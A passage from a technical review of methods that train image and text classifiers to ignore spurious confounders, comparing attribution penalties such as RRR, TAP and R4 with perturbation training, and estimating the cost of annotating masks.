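loss = cross-entropy + λ (mean heat where the mask is 1 − mean heat where the mask is 0)

If the mean heat is 0.2 over the background and 0.5 over the object, the second term is −0.3λ. Moving heat from the background to the object lowers it further. CAMAL scales each map between 0 and 1, so the reward is bounded, unlike a reward for large input gradients.

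Computing a separate Grad-CAM map for each image takes one backward pass per image. Hundal and colleagues instead add up the class scores of all images in a batch and run a single backward pass from the total. Each image's score depends only on its own features, so every image gets the same map as it would from its own backward pass. The method added at most 5% to the training time of ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, and between 30% and 73% for the five other networks they tried. It also works on vision transformers, which cut an image into tiles and process them as a sequence, because the tiles' features can be put back into a grid.

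Six networks were trained on breast ultrasound scans and on photographs of pets and flowers, using masks that outline the object. Accuracy was higher than with ordinary training in 16 of the 18 combinations of network and dataset. The networks were also trained with rough masks from CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The attribution maps overlapped the objects far more with outlines than with CLIP masks, but accuracy was about the same. For the network MaxViT on the pet photographs, overlap was 74.0% with outlines and 4.8% with CLIP masks, while accuracy was 94.1% and 94.3%, respectively.

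The map can therefore improve a lot without the predictions improving. None of these datasets had a planted confounder, and the test images came from the same source as the training images, so the experiment does not test whether CAMAL removes a shortcut. Friedrich and colleagues' earlier result gives some reason to doubt that it does, since fitting Grad-CAM maps to the relevant pixels did nothing against the decoy on Decoy Fashion-MNIST.

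Transformers also have attention weights, which set how much each tile draws on the others. Heo and colleagues penalised a map made from these weights in a small transformer on their version of Decoy MNIST. Average accuracy rose from 10.0% to 19.0%, but worst-group accuracy stayed at 8.1%. A low attention weight on the decoy evidently did not stop the network from using it.

### Expected gradients and influence functions

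A gradient can be zero for a feature that strongly affects the output. Suppose a patch has a strength x between 0 and 1, and a network's score for "benign" is 3x, capped at 1. At full strength the score is capped, so a small change in x has no effect and the gradient is 0. But removing the patch lowers the score from 1 to 0.

Integrated gradients deal with this by averaging the gradient along the straight line from a chosen baseline input to the actual input. The attribution is that average multiplied by the difference between the two inputs. With an unpatched baseline, the gradient is 3 for the first third of the line and 0 for the rest. The average is 1, and so is the attribution, which equals the change in the score.

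The result depends on the baseline, and a black image, a common choice, may make little sense for skin. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, proposed expected gradients, which average over many baselines drawn from the training data:

attribution of feature j = E[(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) · ∂f(x′ + a(x − x′))/∂xⱼ]

Here x′ is a random training example, a is a random number between 0 and 1, and E is the average over both. If half of the baselines have a full-strength patch and half have none, the patch in the example gets an attribution of 0.5. During training, a few random draws per example can approximate the full average. The attributions of all features add up to the model's output for the input minus its average output for the baselines, a property called completeness.

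Erion and colleagues mainly use expected gradients for goals that need no masks, such as making attributions smooth or concentrating them on a few features. They report consistent gains on images, gene expression and health care data. There is less evidence that the method can remove a known confounder. In Rieger and colleagues' tests, training with expected gradients reached 97.8% accuracy on Decoy MNIST. On ColorMNIST, accuracy was only 10.0%, because a strong penalty made the network give the same answer for every image. Rieger and colleagues could not run the method on ISIC because it was too slow and needed too much memory.

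An attribution with better theoretical properties can be harder to train with. Heo and colleagues tried integrated gradients on their harder Decoy MNIST and got a worst-group accuracy of 17.6%, compared with 46.2% for RRR.

Influence functions estimate how a trained model would change if one of its training examples were slightly different. Shao and colleagues (2021) multiplied them by input gradients to form a penalty called RBR ("right for better reasons"). The penalty is large when changing the masked pixels of a training image would change what the model learns.

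In Friedrich and colleagues' comparison, RBR had the highest score of all methods on Decoy MNIST, at 99.1%, and reached 87.6% on Decoy Fashion-MNIST. But on ISIC it lowered accuracy from 88.4% to 80.3%, and training was unstable unless they capped the penalty. Arbitrary masks lowered its score by 22.1 points on Decoy MNIST and 37.3 on Decoy Fashion-MNIST, perhaps because training collapsed into guessing. This sensitivity to wrong masks makes RBR risky to use with masks drawn by people.

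### Activations in deep networks

In *Targeted Activation Penalties Help CNNs Ignore Spurious Signals*, Zhang, Williams and Toni (2024) penalise the network's internal response to the confounder. A convolutional layer keeps the layout of the image, so the response to a tag in the top left corner appears in the top left of the layer's output. Their method, the Targeted Activation Penalty (TAP), first widens the mask by a pixel and shrinks it to the size of the layer's output. It then adds up the layer's channels at each position and penalises the absolute values inside the mask. TAP does this at several depths and averages the results.

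The forward pass already computes these activations, so TAP needs no second derivatives. Zhang and colleagues also prove a link to RRR. In a ReLU network, pushing the relevant activations to zero switches the units off, so the gradients through them also become zero. On VGG-16, training ran at 12.1 steps per second without a penalty, 11.8 with TAP, 2.6 with RRR and 1.7 with RBR. RRR more than doubled memory use, while TAP left it unchanged.

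They tested the methods on 5,232 chest X-rays of children, adding the letters "ABC" to a corner of the healthy ones and "XYZ" to those with pneumonia. At test time they swapped the tags. The table gives F-scores from the extended version of the paper (2023). The F-score combines the share of real cases the network finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct, and a perfect score is 1.

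| Network | Trained on clean images | No penalty | RRR | RBR | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.913 | 0.717 | 0.928 | 0.825 | 0.922 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.919 | 0.711 | 0.891 | 0.923 | 0.923 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.943 | 0.426 | 0.429 | 0.922 | 0.945 |

RRR works well on VGG-16, slightly less well on ResNet-18 and not at all on DenseNet-121. Zhang and colleagues conclude that RRR works less well in deeper networks. TAP matches clean training on all three networks.

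Depth is probably not the whole explanation. Zhang and colleagues chose each penalty strength by testing it on validation images with swapped tags. For RRR on DenseNet-121 they ended up with 0.0000001, ten thousand times weaker than for the other two networks, so that network was trained almost as if there were no penalty. When they replaced the tags with a bright stripe, RRR on the same network reduced reliance on the stripe, but the F-score dropped to about 0.52. In a deep network, a penalty strong enough to work but weak enough to preserve performance may be hard to find, or may not exist.

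RRR also failed, regardless of depth, on a second dataset of 8,260 knee X-rays with five grades of arthritis and a different tag for each grade. With random tags at test time, networks trained on clean images were wrong by 0.49 to 0.60 grades on average. Networks trained on tagged images were wrong by about 1.6 grades without a penalty, 1.17 to 1.23 with RRR and 0.59 to 0.62 with TAP.

The knee data also show that a gradient penalty can appear to work when it has failed. Zhang and colleagues measured what share of the tag's area fell within the strongest quarter of the input gradients. For VGG-16, RRR reduced that share from 66% to 2%, so a heatmap would have looked clean. But in the deepest layer they examined, the tag's whole area was still within the strongest quarter of activations, as it was without a penalty. The share in that layer was 2% for a network trained on clean images and 6%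 with TAP. The RRR network was insensitive to small changes in the tag's pixels but still responded to the tag.

TAP suppresses more than necessary, because a strong activation does not prove that the network uses a feature. Even the networks trained on clean images responded strongly to the tags in their early layers, but their later layers ignored that response. If a mask covered part of a lesion by mistake, TAP would also suppress real evidence. TAP also needs layers that preserve the layout of the image. On Decoy MNIST, with a network of only two convolutional layers, it scored 97.9% with random patches, slightly below RRR's 98.7%.

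### Matching the attribution to the confounder and the network

The choice of attribution should start with the confounder. If the confounder occupies its own region of the image, a mask can separate it from the evidence, and most of the attributions above can work. If it is a colour or texture spread over the object, a mask over locations cannot separate the two, and one has to penalise single pixels, as in CDEP, or remove the cue from the images. A small confounder close to the object requires an attribution at pixel resolution, which rules out Grad-CAM.

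The attribution over the confounder also has to be noticeably above zero in the uncorrected network, since a penalty cannot lower a value that is already near zero. An easy check before training is to change or remove the confounder in a few images and see whether the prediction changes, and whether the attribution over the confounder was large in the originals. Friedrich and colleagues show a Decoy MNIST image for which an ordinary network's Grad-CAM map does not highlight the decoy, although the network's accuracy makes it obvious that it relies on decoys.

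For a small network that can be trained in full, RRR is the sensible default. It is simple, arbitrary masks affect it little, and it has done at least as well as CDEP against most confounders in a fixed position. For a deep convolutional network, TAP needs much less computation and has better results, though these were reported by its inventors and come from tests with artificial tags and stripes. CDEP makes most sense when the early layers of a pretrained network stay frozen, as they did in its best result on ISIC.

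Published rankings differ, so whichever attribution is constrained, a comparison should probably give every method the same tuning effort and include two simple controls. One is to drop the confounded examples. On ISIC, this scored within 0.01 of CDEP. The other is to train with arbitrary masks. If accuracy rises almost as much as with real masks, as it did for CDEP on Decoy MNIST, real masks are not worth collecting for that method.

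## Making the penalty hold away from the training points

An attribution penalty applies only at the training examples, whichever attribution it constrains. A network can be insensitive to small changes in a confounder at every training example and still depend on whether the confounder is present. This may have happened with the knee X-rays, where RRR removed the tags from the gradient heatmaps but the network kept responding to the tags.

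### A zero gradient with total reliance

Suppose a feature x is 1 when a patch is in view and 0 when it is not, and never takes another value in the training data. A network's score for "benign" is

f(x) = 3x² − 2x³

The derivative is 6x − 6x², which is zero at x = 0 and x = 1. RRR uses the gradient only at those two values, so its penalty is zero at any strength. Yet the score rises from 0 without the patch to 1 with it, and the network classifies by the patch alone.

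The capped score in the previous section had a milder form of this fault, because its gradient was zero only when the patch was at full strength. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) contains a similar example.

RRR could still penalise that score at x = 0, where it is steep. But in the ISIC data only the patched images have masks, so the penalty never applies at x = 0, and a network can satisfy it with a score that is flat only where the patch is present.

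The cubic is also a fairly ordinary function. Its steepest slope is 1.5, compared with 1 for a straight line between the same two points. Many real confounders, such as sticking plasters, are either present or absent in an image, so the training set has no intermediate cases.

### Why gradient penalties depend on smoothing

If a score has zero slope at both 0 and 1, its slope must change for the score to rise in between. If its second derivative never exceeds M in size, the slope at any point is at most M times the distance to the nearer end. Integrating this bound from 0 to 1 limits the total change to M/4. A rise of 1 therefore requires a second derivative of at least 4 in size somewhere, and a network smooth enough to keep M below 0.4 could change its score by no more than 0.1.

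So a gradient penalty can work if something else keeps the network smooth. RRR uses weight decay for this, which acts on all the weights and so also smooths the network's response to the lesion.

Heo and colleagues show the effect on a toy dataset with two features, where only the horizontal one should matter. They trained a small network with RRR and no weight decay. The boundary between the classes was vertical at every training point, as the penalty requires, but it curved elsewhere, so moving a point up or down could change its class. With strong weight decay, the boundary became nearly straight.

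They also analyse the problem with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions that is updated with data. Its length scale sets how far an input has to move before the output changes much, so a long length scale means a smooth function. They fit a function of two features, one of which is irrelevant, and add the information that the gradient for the irrelevant feature is zero at every training point. Then they derive a lower bound on how much the function changes when that feature moves. The bound is proportional to the size of the move and to the average of 1/(length scale)², so making it small requires long length scales.

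The result is better read as a description of how the change scales than as a strict guarantee. The constants in the bound depend on the training data and can be negative, in which case the bound rules nothing out. The derivation also assumes that the move is small compared with the distance to the training points.

In a Gaussian process, a separate length scale for each feature would solve the problem, since one could smooth the irrelevant feature without smoothing the other. Heo and colleagues point out that a deep network has no such setting. For a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, they find that the possible change in the output grows with the sum of the squared weights, even when every masked gradient is zero. A unit that is off at a training image adds nothing to the gradient there, but it can switch on when the masked features change.

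Later experiments are consistent with this account. When Ghitu and colleagues varied the weight decay on Decoy MNIST, RRR's accuracy fell quickly on either side of the tuned value.

### Training on changed inputs

An alternative is to change the masked features during training and require the network to give the same answer. Heo and colleagues use this loss for each example:

loss = cross-entropy at x + α · max cross-entropy at (x + m · v), with every |vⱼ| ≤ r

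Here v is a change to the input, and multiplying it by the mask m confines it to the irrelevant features. The range r limits how much each feature can change, and α weights the second term. The label stays the same, and the loss contains no attribution term.

In the cubic example, suppose x must stay between 0 and 1, and take a patched benign lesion, which has x = 1. With r = 1, the worst change removes the patch and lowers the score from 1 to 0, which greatly increases the cross-entropy. With r = 0.1, x can fall only to 0.9, where the score is still 0.972, so the loss barely increases even though the classifier relies on the patch. The range r therefore has to be comparable to the difference the confounder makes in real inputs.

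Finding the worst change exactly is too hard with a deep network, so Heo and colleagues try three approximations. The simplest, Avg-Ex, averages the loss over several copies of the input with random noise added to the masked features, but random noise rarely comes close to the worst case.

PGD-Ex searches for a bad change by projected gradient descent, a standard way of constructing adversarial attacks. It takes seven steps, each in the direction that raises the loss, and after each step pulls any value beyond r back to the limit. The search can stop at a change that is only locally the worst. In the cubic example, a search that started exactly at the training point would never move, because the gradient there is zero. Starting from a random nearby point avoids this.

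IBP-Ex uses interval bound propagation, which replaces each masked feature with the range of values it could take and calculates a range for each later quantity. If the border irregularity x₁ is 2 and the patch x₂ can be anywhere from 0 to 1, the hidden unit ReLU(3x₂ − x₁) from the earlier example has a value between −2 and 1 before the ReLU and between 0 and 1 after it. Continuing through the layers gives a range for each class score. The loss then combines the lowest possible score for the correct class with the highest possible score for every other class. If the correct class still scores highest, no change to the masked features within their ranges can alter the prediction.

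The bounds behind this guarantee are loose. Suppose the next layer subtracts one such unit from an identical copy. The true difference is always 0, but interval arithmetic treats the two as independent and gives a range from −1 to 1. Errors like this build up from layer to layer, and Heo and colleagues recommend the method only for small networks.

Their Gaussian-process analysis supports training on changed inputs. They define coverage as the largest distance, along the irrelevant feature, from any possible input to the nearest input on which the network has a low loss. The bound on the change in the output is proportional to this distance. If training succeeds for every value of the irrelevant feature, the distance is zero and the function need not be smooth. On the two-feature toy data, IBP-Ex produced a nearly vertical boundary without weight decay.

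### The problem of many irrelevant features

Coverage is harder to achieve when the mask contains many features. Heo and colleagues show this with a linear model that predicts a number y. It has D irrelevant features, each exactly equal to y in the training data, and one core feature equal to y plus noise with variance 1/K. Training adds random noise with variance 1 to the irrelevant features. The best-fitting weights are

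1/(D + K) for each irrelevant feature, and K/(K + D) for the core feature

With K = 10 and one irrelevant feature, the core feature has a weight of 10/11, or about 0.91. With 990 irrelevant features, its weight falls to 10/1,000, or 0.01, and the irrelevant features share the other 0.99.

This is because independent noise averages out. One noisy copy of y has variance 1, ten times that of the core feature, but the average of 990 copies has variance 1/990, about a hundredth of the core feature's. The average therefore predicts y better than the core feature does, even though training has corrupted every feature in it.

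This result applies only to random changes. A worst-case change would move all 990 features in the same direction, so their effects would not cancel. In a linear model that change is easy to find, because the gradient gives its direction exactly. The example is therefore more an analogy than an explanation for PGD-Ex and IBP-Ex. A deep network with many masked features makes PGD-Ex's search less reliable and IBP-Ex's intervals looser.

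Heo and colleagues respond by adding the RRR penalty to the perturbation loss. The two have complementary weaknesses. The penalty directly reduces sensitivity to each masked feature, however many there are, but only near the training points. Perturbations cover inputs further from those points but can miss changes in the model's output when there are many features to vary.

### What the combination achieved

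The table gives worst-group accuracy, as a percentage, in Heo and colleagues' tests. The groups are the ten digits for Decoy MNIST, the two classes for the plant leaves, and the three combinations of label and patch for ISIC.

| Training | Decoy MNIST | Plant leaves | ISIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.5 | 54.8 | 55.9 |
| RRR | 46.2 | 68.2 | 60.2 |
| Random noise (Avg-Ex) | 19.5 | 64.5 | 55.2 |
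| Gradient search (PGD-Ex) | 51.4 | 78.5 | 64.4 |
| Interval bounds (IBP-Ex) | 47.6 | 73.8 | 64.2 |
| Gradient search + RRR | 95.8 | 76.7 | 67.5 |
| Interval bounds + RRR | 95.0 | 80.1 | 65.2 |

On Decoy MNIST, no single method gets much above 50%, but both combinations reach about 95%. The decoy covers half the image, so the mask covers about half of the 2,352 input values, and every masked value reveals the label.

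The gradients of the trained networks help explain the gain. With RRR, the median size of the masked gradient was 0.0023, but this was still about a quarter the size of the unmasked gradient, because RRR had also made the network less sensitive to the digit. With interval bounds, the masked gradient was a twentieth the size of the unmasked one, but its size was 6.7, so the network was still sensitive to the decoy. Combining the two methods made both the masked gradient and its ratio to the unmasked gradient small.

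The benefit of adding an attribution penalty to perturbations depends on which penalty is used. On Decoy MNIST, adding RRR to gradient search raised worst-group accuracy from 51.4% to 95.8%, while adding contextual decomposition raised it to only 64.2% and integrated gradients to 62.1%. In a small transformer, adding a penalty on the attention map changed worst-group accuracy from 37.4% to 39.4%, which is within the variation between runs.

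The combination did not need precise tuning. With gradient search, worst-group accuracy stayed above 90% for penalty strengths from 0.1 to 1.5 and for perturbation ranges from 1 to 4. Accuracy fell to 30.0% when the perturbation range was only 0.1, as the cubic example suggests it would.

On the plant leaves, interval bounds with RRR did best, and the score varied by only 0.3 points between runs. A second test adds random noise to the background instead of painting it over, which measures behaviour away from the training points more directly. With mild noise, RRR scored 66.1% in the worst group and gradient search with RRR scored 67.2%. With the heaviest noise, RRR fell to 34.8% and gradient search with RRR to 50.8%. The network trained with gradient search had already seen altered backgrounds, which gave it some advantage in this comparison.

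The ISIC gains are smaller and less certain. Gradient search with RRR correctly classified 69.6% of unpatched benign lesions and 70.4% of malignant ones, 2.5 and 7.2 percentage points more than RRR alone. Most of the improvement over RRR comes from missing fewer cancers, though ordinary training missed even fewer.

Group distributionally robust optimisation is an alternative that takes less annotation than masks, since it needs only a group label for each image. It gives extra weight to whichever group has the highest loss. It reached 58.5% in the worst group on ISIC, though with a spread of 10.7 points between runs. It reached 28.1% on Decoy MNIST, where every training image contains a decoy that matches its label, so the training set has no group in which the shortcut fails.

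Heo and colleagues also tested reliance on the patch directly, by painting over it with an average colour in the patched benign images. Accuracy fell from 99.0% to 62.2% after gradient search, from 98.5% to 81.6% after interval bounds, and from 99.6% to 82.5% after interval bounds with RRR. All three networks still seem to use the patch, although part of the drop could come from the painted area looking unnatural. The results also varied by 10 to 17 points between runs, which makes the ranking of the three unreliable.

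On ISIC, training with RRR took 2.3 times as long as ordinary training, compared with 2.2 times for interval bounds and 4.9 times for gradient search. Adding RRR to interval bounds raised the figure to 3.5 times, and adding it to gradient search raised it to 7.0 times.

Other evidence also favours changing the inputs. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, found that training on images showing only the object improved robustness more than penalising attributions did.

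### Penalising the gradient across a neighbourhood

Ghitu and colleagues keep the attribution penalty but apply it to a region around each training example. They call the method R4, for "robustly right for the right reasons". Its loss is

loss = cross-entropy + λ · max ‖m · ∂f(x + m · v)/∂x‖, with ‖v‖ < ε

The double bars stand for the length of a vector, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. RRR uses the masked gradient only at x, whereas R4 uses the largest masked gradient at any point reachable from x by changing the masked features by a total distance of less than ε.

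Keeping this maximum small limits the effect of the confounder. If only the masked features of a training input change, by a distance of at most ε, the change in the output equals the average slope along the straight line between the two inputs, multiplied by the distance. If the masked gradient has length at most δ everywhere in the region, the average slope is at most δ, so the output changes by at most δε.

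In the original Decoy MNIST, the decoy square has 16 pixels, with a shade of 180 beside a 3 and 80 beside a 7. On a scale from 0 to 1, turning one decoy into the other changes each pixel by about 0.39, so the total distance is √16 × 0.39, or about 1.57. To guarantee that this swap changes the output by at most 0.1, the masked gradient would have to stay below 0.064 throughout a region of that radius.

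The cubic no longer escapes the penalty. Between the two training values, its gradient reaches 1.5 at the midpoint and is already 0.54 at a distance of 0.1 from either value. At that distance the output has changed by only 0.028, so a penalty on gradients can detect the reliance within a smaller region than a penalty on outputs would need. A function that stayed flat within ε of each training value and rose only beyond that would still escape the penalty.

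Ghitu and colleagues derive a weaker guarantee, δε(1 + ε/2). In their proof, they assume that a limit on the gradient also limits its rate of change, which does not follow. For example, the function 0.01 sin(100x) never has a slope above 1, but its second derivative reaches 100. They then argue that R4 should beat interval bounds with RRR because the older method leaves out the extra term, δε²/2. The guarantee holds without that term, so this is a weak argument for R4, and R4's test results are better evidence.

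A second theoretical comparison, for linear models, is no more decisive. A linear model has the same gradient everywhere, so searching a neighbourhood for a larger gradient adds nothing to RRR.

### Three ways to approximate the maximum

Finding the largest gradient exactly is also impractical. R4 has three variants, which correspond to the three perturbation methods. Rand-R4 makes random changes to the masked features, computes the gradient at each changed input and keeps the largest. Adv-R4 searches step by step for the change that maximizes the gradient. Both can miss the true maximum, so a small value does not prove that the guarantee holds.

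Cert-R4 applies interval arithmetic to the forward pass and then to the backward pass, which gives a range for every entry of the input gradient. These ranges can overestimate the true maximum but never underestimate it, so the guarantee holds, though only within distance ε of examples that have masks.

The published formulas for the variants differ from the loss above only in that they measure how far the gradient moves from its value at the training point, not how large it is. A network with the score 3x relies heavily on the patch, but its gradient is 3 everywhere, so that measure would be zero. A correct guarantee has to include the gradient's length at the training point. If that length is g and the gradient moves by at most δ, the output can change by up to (g + δ)ε.

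### Benchmark results for R4

The table shows worst-group accuracy in Ghitu and colleagues' tests, with the standard deviation across runs after each figure. Decoy DERM consists of skin lesion images with a small patch in a corner. The patch's colour matches the class in training but not in testing.

| Training | Decoy MNIST | Decoy DERM | ISIC | Plant leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22.4 ± 1.7 | 48.4 ± 0.0 | 51.7 ± 3.1 | 52.5 ± 10.0 |
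| RRR | 85.4 ± 5.9 | 68.3 ± 8.8 | 63.0 ± 4.1 | 64.8 ± 20.6 |
| Interval bounds + RRR | 88.1 ± 1.9 | 70.1 ± 5.6 | 70.9 ± 2.1 | 76.0 ± 5.1 |
| Rand-R4 | 88.9 ± 1.4 | 69.5 ± 0.4 | 78.2 ± 4.5 | 66.5 ± 29.2 |
| Adv-R4 | 89.5 ± 1.2 | 70.5 ± 1.3 | 66.7 ± 1.9 | 79.2 ± 5.7 |
| Cert-R4 | 94.7 ± 0.4 | 78.1 ± 4.9 | 71.5 ± 9.2 | 82.3 ± 1.1 |

Cert-R4's advantage is clearest on the two datasets with planted decoys, where it beats the older combination by 7 to 8 points. On ISIC the two are level. Rand-R4 scores highest on ISIC, but on the plant leaves its standard deviation is 29.2 points, so a single run could do better than Cert-R4 or worse than guessing. Random sampling is therefore a poor choice for the leaves, which the ISIC result alone would not have shown.

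The plant result also depends on how well the older method, interval bounds with RRR, performs. It scored 76.0% here but 80.1% in Heo and colleagues' tests, and the higher score would leave Cert-R4 only about 2 points ahead. Because the networks differ slightly, neither gap is exact. Wicker and Piratla worked on both papers, so the results still need an independent check.

A simpler way to make the gradient more reliable is to average it over noisy copies of the input, but this helped much less. RRR with averaged gradients scored 85.3% on Decoy MNIST and 64.6% on ISIC, about the same as plain RRR.

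Ghitu and colleagues also measured how much the input gradient of masked and unmasked features can vary near a training example. On Decoy DERM, this variation was about 5,800 for both after RRR. After Cert-R4 it was 1.3 for the masked features and 454 for the others, so training had flattened the network's response to the patch while still letting it respond to the lesion. This measure favours Cert-R4, which reduces nearly the same quantity during training.

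No such selectivity appeared on the real confounders. After Cert-R4, the figures for masked and unmasked features were 0.90 and 1.07 on ISIC, and 89 and 98 on the plant leaves. On ISIC, RRR had reduced both figures, to 0.0017 and 0.002, from about 0.4 after ordinary training. Ghitu and colleagues suggest that the large masks on the leaf images limit the benefit of Cert-R4, but that cannot explain the ISIC result, because the masks there cover only patches. In their tests, R4 tolerated missing masks better than damaged ones.

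### Text

Words can't be changed by small amounts, so R4 needs a different kind of neighbourhood for text. A language model represents each word by a list of numbers called an embedding, and RRR for text penalises the gradient with respect to the embeddings of the marked words. Ghitu and colleagues build neighbouring inputs by swapping marked words for others from a list of known spurious words. Rand-R4 chooses replacements at random several times and uses the largest gradients. Adv-R4 goes through the marked words in order and, for each one, picks the replacement that gives the largest gradient.

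They tested this with the language model BERT on Decoy IMDB, the film reviews that start with "spielberg" or "jonah". Worst-group accuracy was 0.1% after ordinary training. It rose to 64.7% with RRR (standard deviation 19.7 points), 74.0% with Rand-R4 (5.4 points) and 83.0% with Adv-R4 (12.3 points). With standard deviations this large, this ranking of the methods is plausible but uncertain.

The guarantee for continuous inputs does not apply to text, because R4 for text computes gradients only at real words and nothing limits the gradient along the line between two embeddings. The cubic function could therefore reappear, with "jonah" at 0 and "spielberg" at 1. A more direct remedy would be to swap the words and require the same prediction, as the perturbation methods do for images.

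### Which variants work in larger networks

The certified method, Cert-R4, needs the fewest gradient computations of the three. Ghitu and colleagues report that it needs the equivalent of two forward and backward passes per example, while Rand-R4 needs one per random sample and Adv-R4 needs two per search step. With ten samples or ten search steps, that comes to ten passes for Rand-R4 and twenty for Adv-R4.

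But Cert-R4 works only in small networks, because its intervals widen with every layer. For this reason, Ghitu and colleagues left all the interval methods out of their tests on ResNet-18 and BERT. Even on Decoy MNIST, where their main network had a single hidden layer, Cert-R4's accuracy dropped quickly when they added layers without retuning. Rand-R4 and Adv-R4 lost less accuracy, and at three layers they led RRR and IBP-Ex by up to 40 points.

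For a larger network, the choice is between Rand-R4, Adv-R4 and gradient search with RRR. Both groups tested on images by fine-tuning a pretrained ResNet-18 to recognise six classes from Salient ImageNet. They report relative core sensitivity, which has a maximum of 100 and is higher when noise in the relevant regions harms accuracy more than noise elsewhere does.

In Ghitu and colleagues' tests, the score was 48.5 after ordinary training, 51.6 with RRR, 62.4 with Rand-R4 and 68.5 with Adv-R4. Adv-R4 kept the ordinary network's accuracy of 99.1%, while RRR lowered it to 95.5%. In Heo and colleagues' tests, gradient search with RRR raised the score from 47.9 to 65.0 and lowered accuracy from 96.4% to 94.6%. When they added noise to the irrelevant regions, the resulting network's accuracy fell to 93.8%, while the ordinary network's fell to 87.5%.

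The improvements are similar, and neither paper compares Adv-R4 with gradient search plus RRR on the same data split. Someone with a large network would have to try both, running each several times with a perturbation range wide enough to cover the confounder's real variation.

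## Getting masks from people: what to ask for, how many and at what cost

Every method described so far needs masks that someone has to make. Their total cost is the number of masks multiplied by the time per mask and the annotator's rate of pay. The number of masks and the time per mask can each vary by a factor of ten or more, depending on what annotators have to draw and how training uses the masks.

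### How long a mask takes

The best measurements come from research on segmentation, in which a network learns to outline objects. *What's the Point* (Bearman, Russakovsky and colleagues, 2015) timed crowd workers as they marked objects in PASCAL VOC, a set of everyday photographs with 20 object categories. Clicking on an object took a median of 2.4 seconds, and scribbling on it took 10.9 seconds. For a full outline, the paper used a figure of 79 seconds from COCO, another photograph collection.

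Drawing a box used to take 34.5 seconds, nearly half as long as an outline, because annotators had to guess where the corners of an imaginary rectangle would fall and then adjust them. *Extreme clicking for efficient object annotation* (2017) cut this to 7 seconds at the same quality by having annotators click on the object's top, bottom, leftmost and rightmost points. The average was 7.4 seconds per box across the whole of *The Open Images Dataset V4* (2018), but annotators first had to qualify on 800 practice boxes, which makes sense only for a large project.

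Times per image are longer because an annotator also has to check what the image contains. Bearman and colleagues estimate a total of 22.1 seconds per image for points, 34.9 for scribbles and 239.7 for outlines. Each total includes 18.5 seconds for confirming that absent categories are absent, at one second per category. Someone masking a single known confounder has to check each image only for that confounder.

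Suppose we want masks for the coloured patches in the ISIC skin images. About half of the 19,372 benign images have a patch, so there are roughly 9,700 images to mark. Checking all 21,654 images for patches takes 6 hours at one second each. The table combines this search time with the drawing times above.

| Mark on each patch | Seconds per mark | Hours for all 9,700 patches | Patches marked in 10 hours |
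|---|---|---|---|
| Point | 2.4 | 12 | 7,800 |
| Box | 7 | 25 | 3,900 |
| Scribble | 10.9 | 35 | 2,700 |
| Outline | 79 | 219 | 440 |

In ten hours, annotators can draw boxes for 40% of the patches but outlines for less than 5%. *Instance Segmentation with Point Supervision* (2019) reports a similar comparison for photographs, in which 8.13 hours is enough to mark points on 1,325 images or draw outlines on 122. A segmentation network trained on the points clearly beat one trained on the outlines.

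Points are less useful for an attribution penalty, because a mask has to cover an area. If only one pixel of a patch has its gradient penalised, the network can still use the others. A point is enough only if the confounder has a known size, as a printed hospital tag might, so that software can draw a fixed rectangle around the point.

Extra clicks inside a box can capture more of the object's shape. In *Pointly-Supervised Instance Segmentation* (2021), annotators labelled points inside an existing box as object or background, taking 0.9 seconds per point. Drawing a box and labelling ten points takes about 16 seconds, a fifth of the time needed to draw an outline.

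*From colouring-in to pointillism* (2022) describes a method that needs no drawing. Annotators answered yes-or-no questions about single points, taking 0.8 seconds per question. Labelling fifty points per photograph took 60 seconds, compared with 216 seconds for outlines, and a network trained on those points reached 96% of the performance of one trained on dense labels. But two or three people answered each question to reduce noise, so the total annotator time was 120 to 180 seconds per photograph.

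All of these times come from crowd workers marking everyday objects. A dermatologist outlining a lesion with an indistinct border would probably need more than 79 seconds, and each hour would cost more. It therefore helps to separate deciding what is irrelevant from drawing the masks. A doctor should decide whether a sticking plaster can matter to a diagnosis, but anyone can draw a box around one. A doctor may still need to mark the lesion itself in every image.

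Heo and colleagues point out that software can make the masks without an annotator when the irrelevant feature is systematic or easy to recognise. For example, a simple colour rule finds the ISIC patches.

### How many masks training needs

The lowest figure comes from the toy images with two valid rules. Ross and colleagues needed masks on about 1,000 examples, or 5% of the training set, to make the network switch from the corner rule to the top-row rule. When they included masked examples in every batch, 50 were enough, or about 0.2%.

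A batch is the group of examples used in one training step, here 256. If 50 masked examples are scattered at random among 20,000, about half of the batches contain none, and nothing in those steps discourages the corner rule. This probably explains the difference. Putting masked examples in every batch requires no extra annotation, so it is worth doing whenever masks are scarce.

Fifty masks are unlikely to be enough for real images. In the toy task the corners are always in the same place, so all 50 masks are identical. Sticking plasters vary in position, size and colour, and the network has to learn to ignore all of them.

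Ghitu and colleagues report that R4, which penalises gradients in a region around each example, works with masks on 20% of the training set. On Decoy MNIST, the certified version, Cert-R4, kept almost the same accuracy as they removed masks, until none were left, whereas RRR and training with interval bounds got worse quickly.

That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of masks, because Ghitu and colleagues also reduced the weight decay in proportion to the share of masks. When they kept the weight decay fixed, removing masks barely affected RRR on Decoy MNIST, whereas changing the weight decay had a large effect. Part of RRR's apparent dependence on masks was therefore dependence on the smoothing that weight decay provides. Cert-R4 used no weight decay on Decoy MNIST, so its result there is easier to interpret. On Decoy DERM, the skin images with a planted patch, most methods did slightly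 worse with fewer masks.

Ghitu and colleagues suggest that in many earlier methods, weight decay may control reliance on the confounder more than the masks do. A test by Friedrich and colleagues is evidence against the strongest version of this idea. RRR gained far more accuracy from correct masks than from arbitrary ones, so the location of the masks did matter.

### Boxes instead of outlines

Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023), in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, tested whether boxes can replace outlines. They fine-tuned pretrained 50-layer networks on PASCAL VOC and COCO to name every kind of object in a photograph. The boxes mark the relevant region, so m in the formulas below is 0 inside a box and 1 outside it.

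They propose an energy loss, which depends only on how the attribution divides between the inside and the outside of the box:

energy loss = −Σⱼ (1 − mⱼ) aⱼ⁺ / Σⱼ aⱼ⁺

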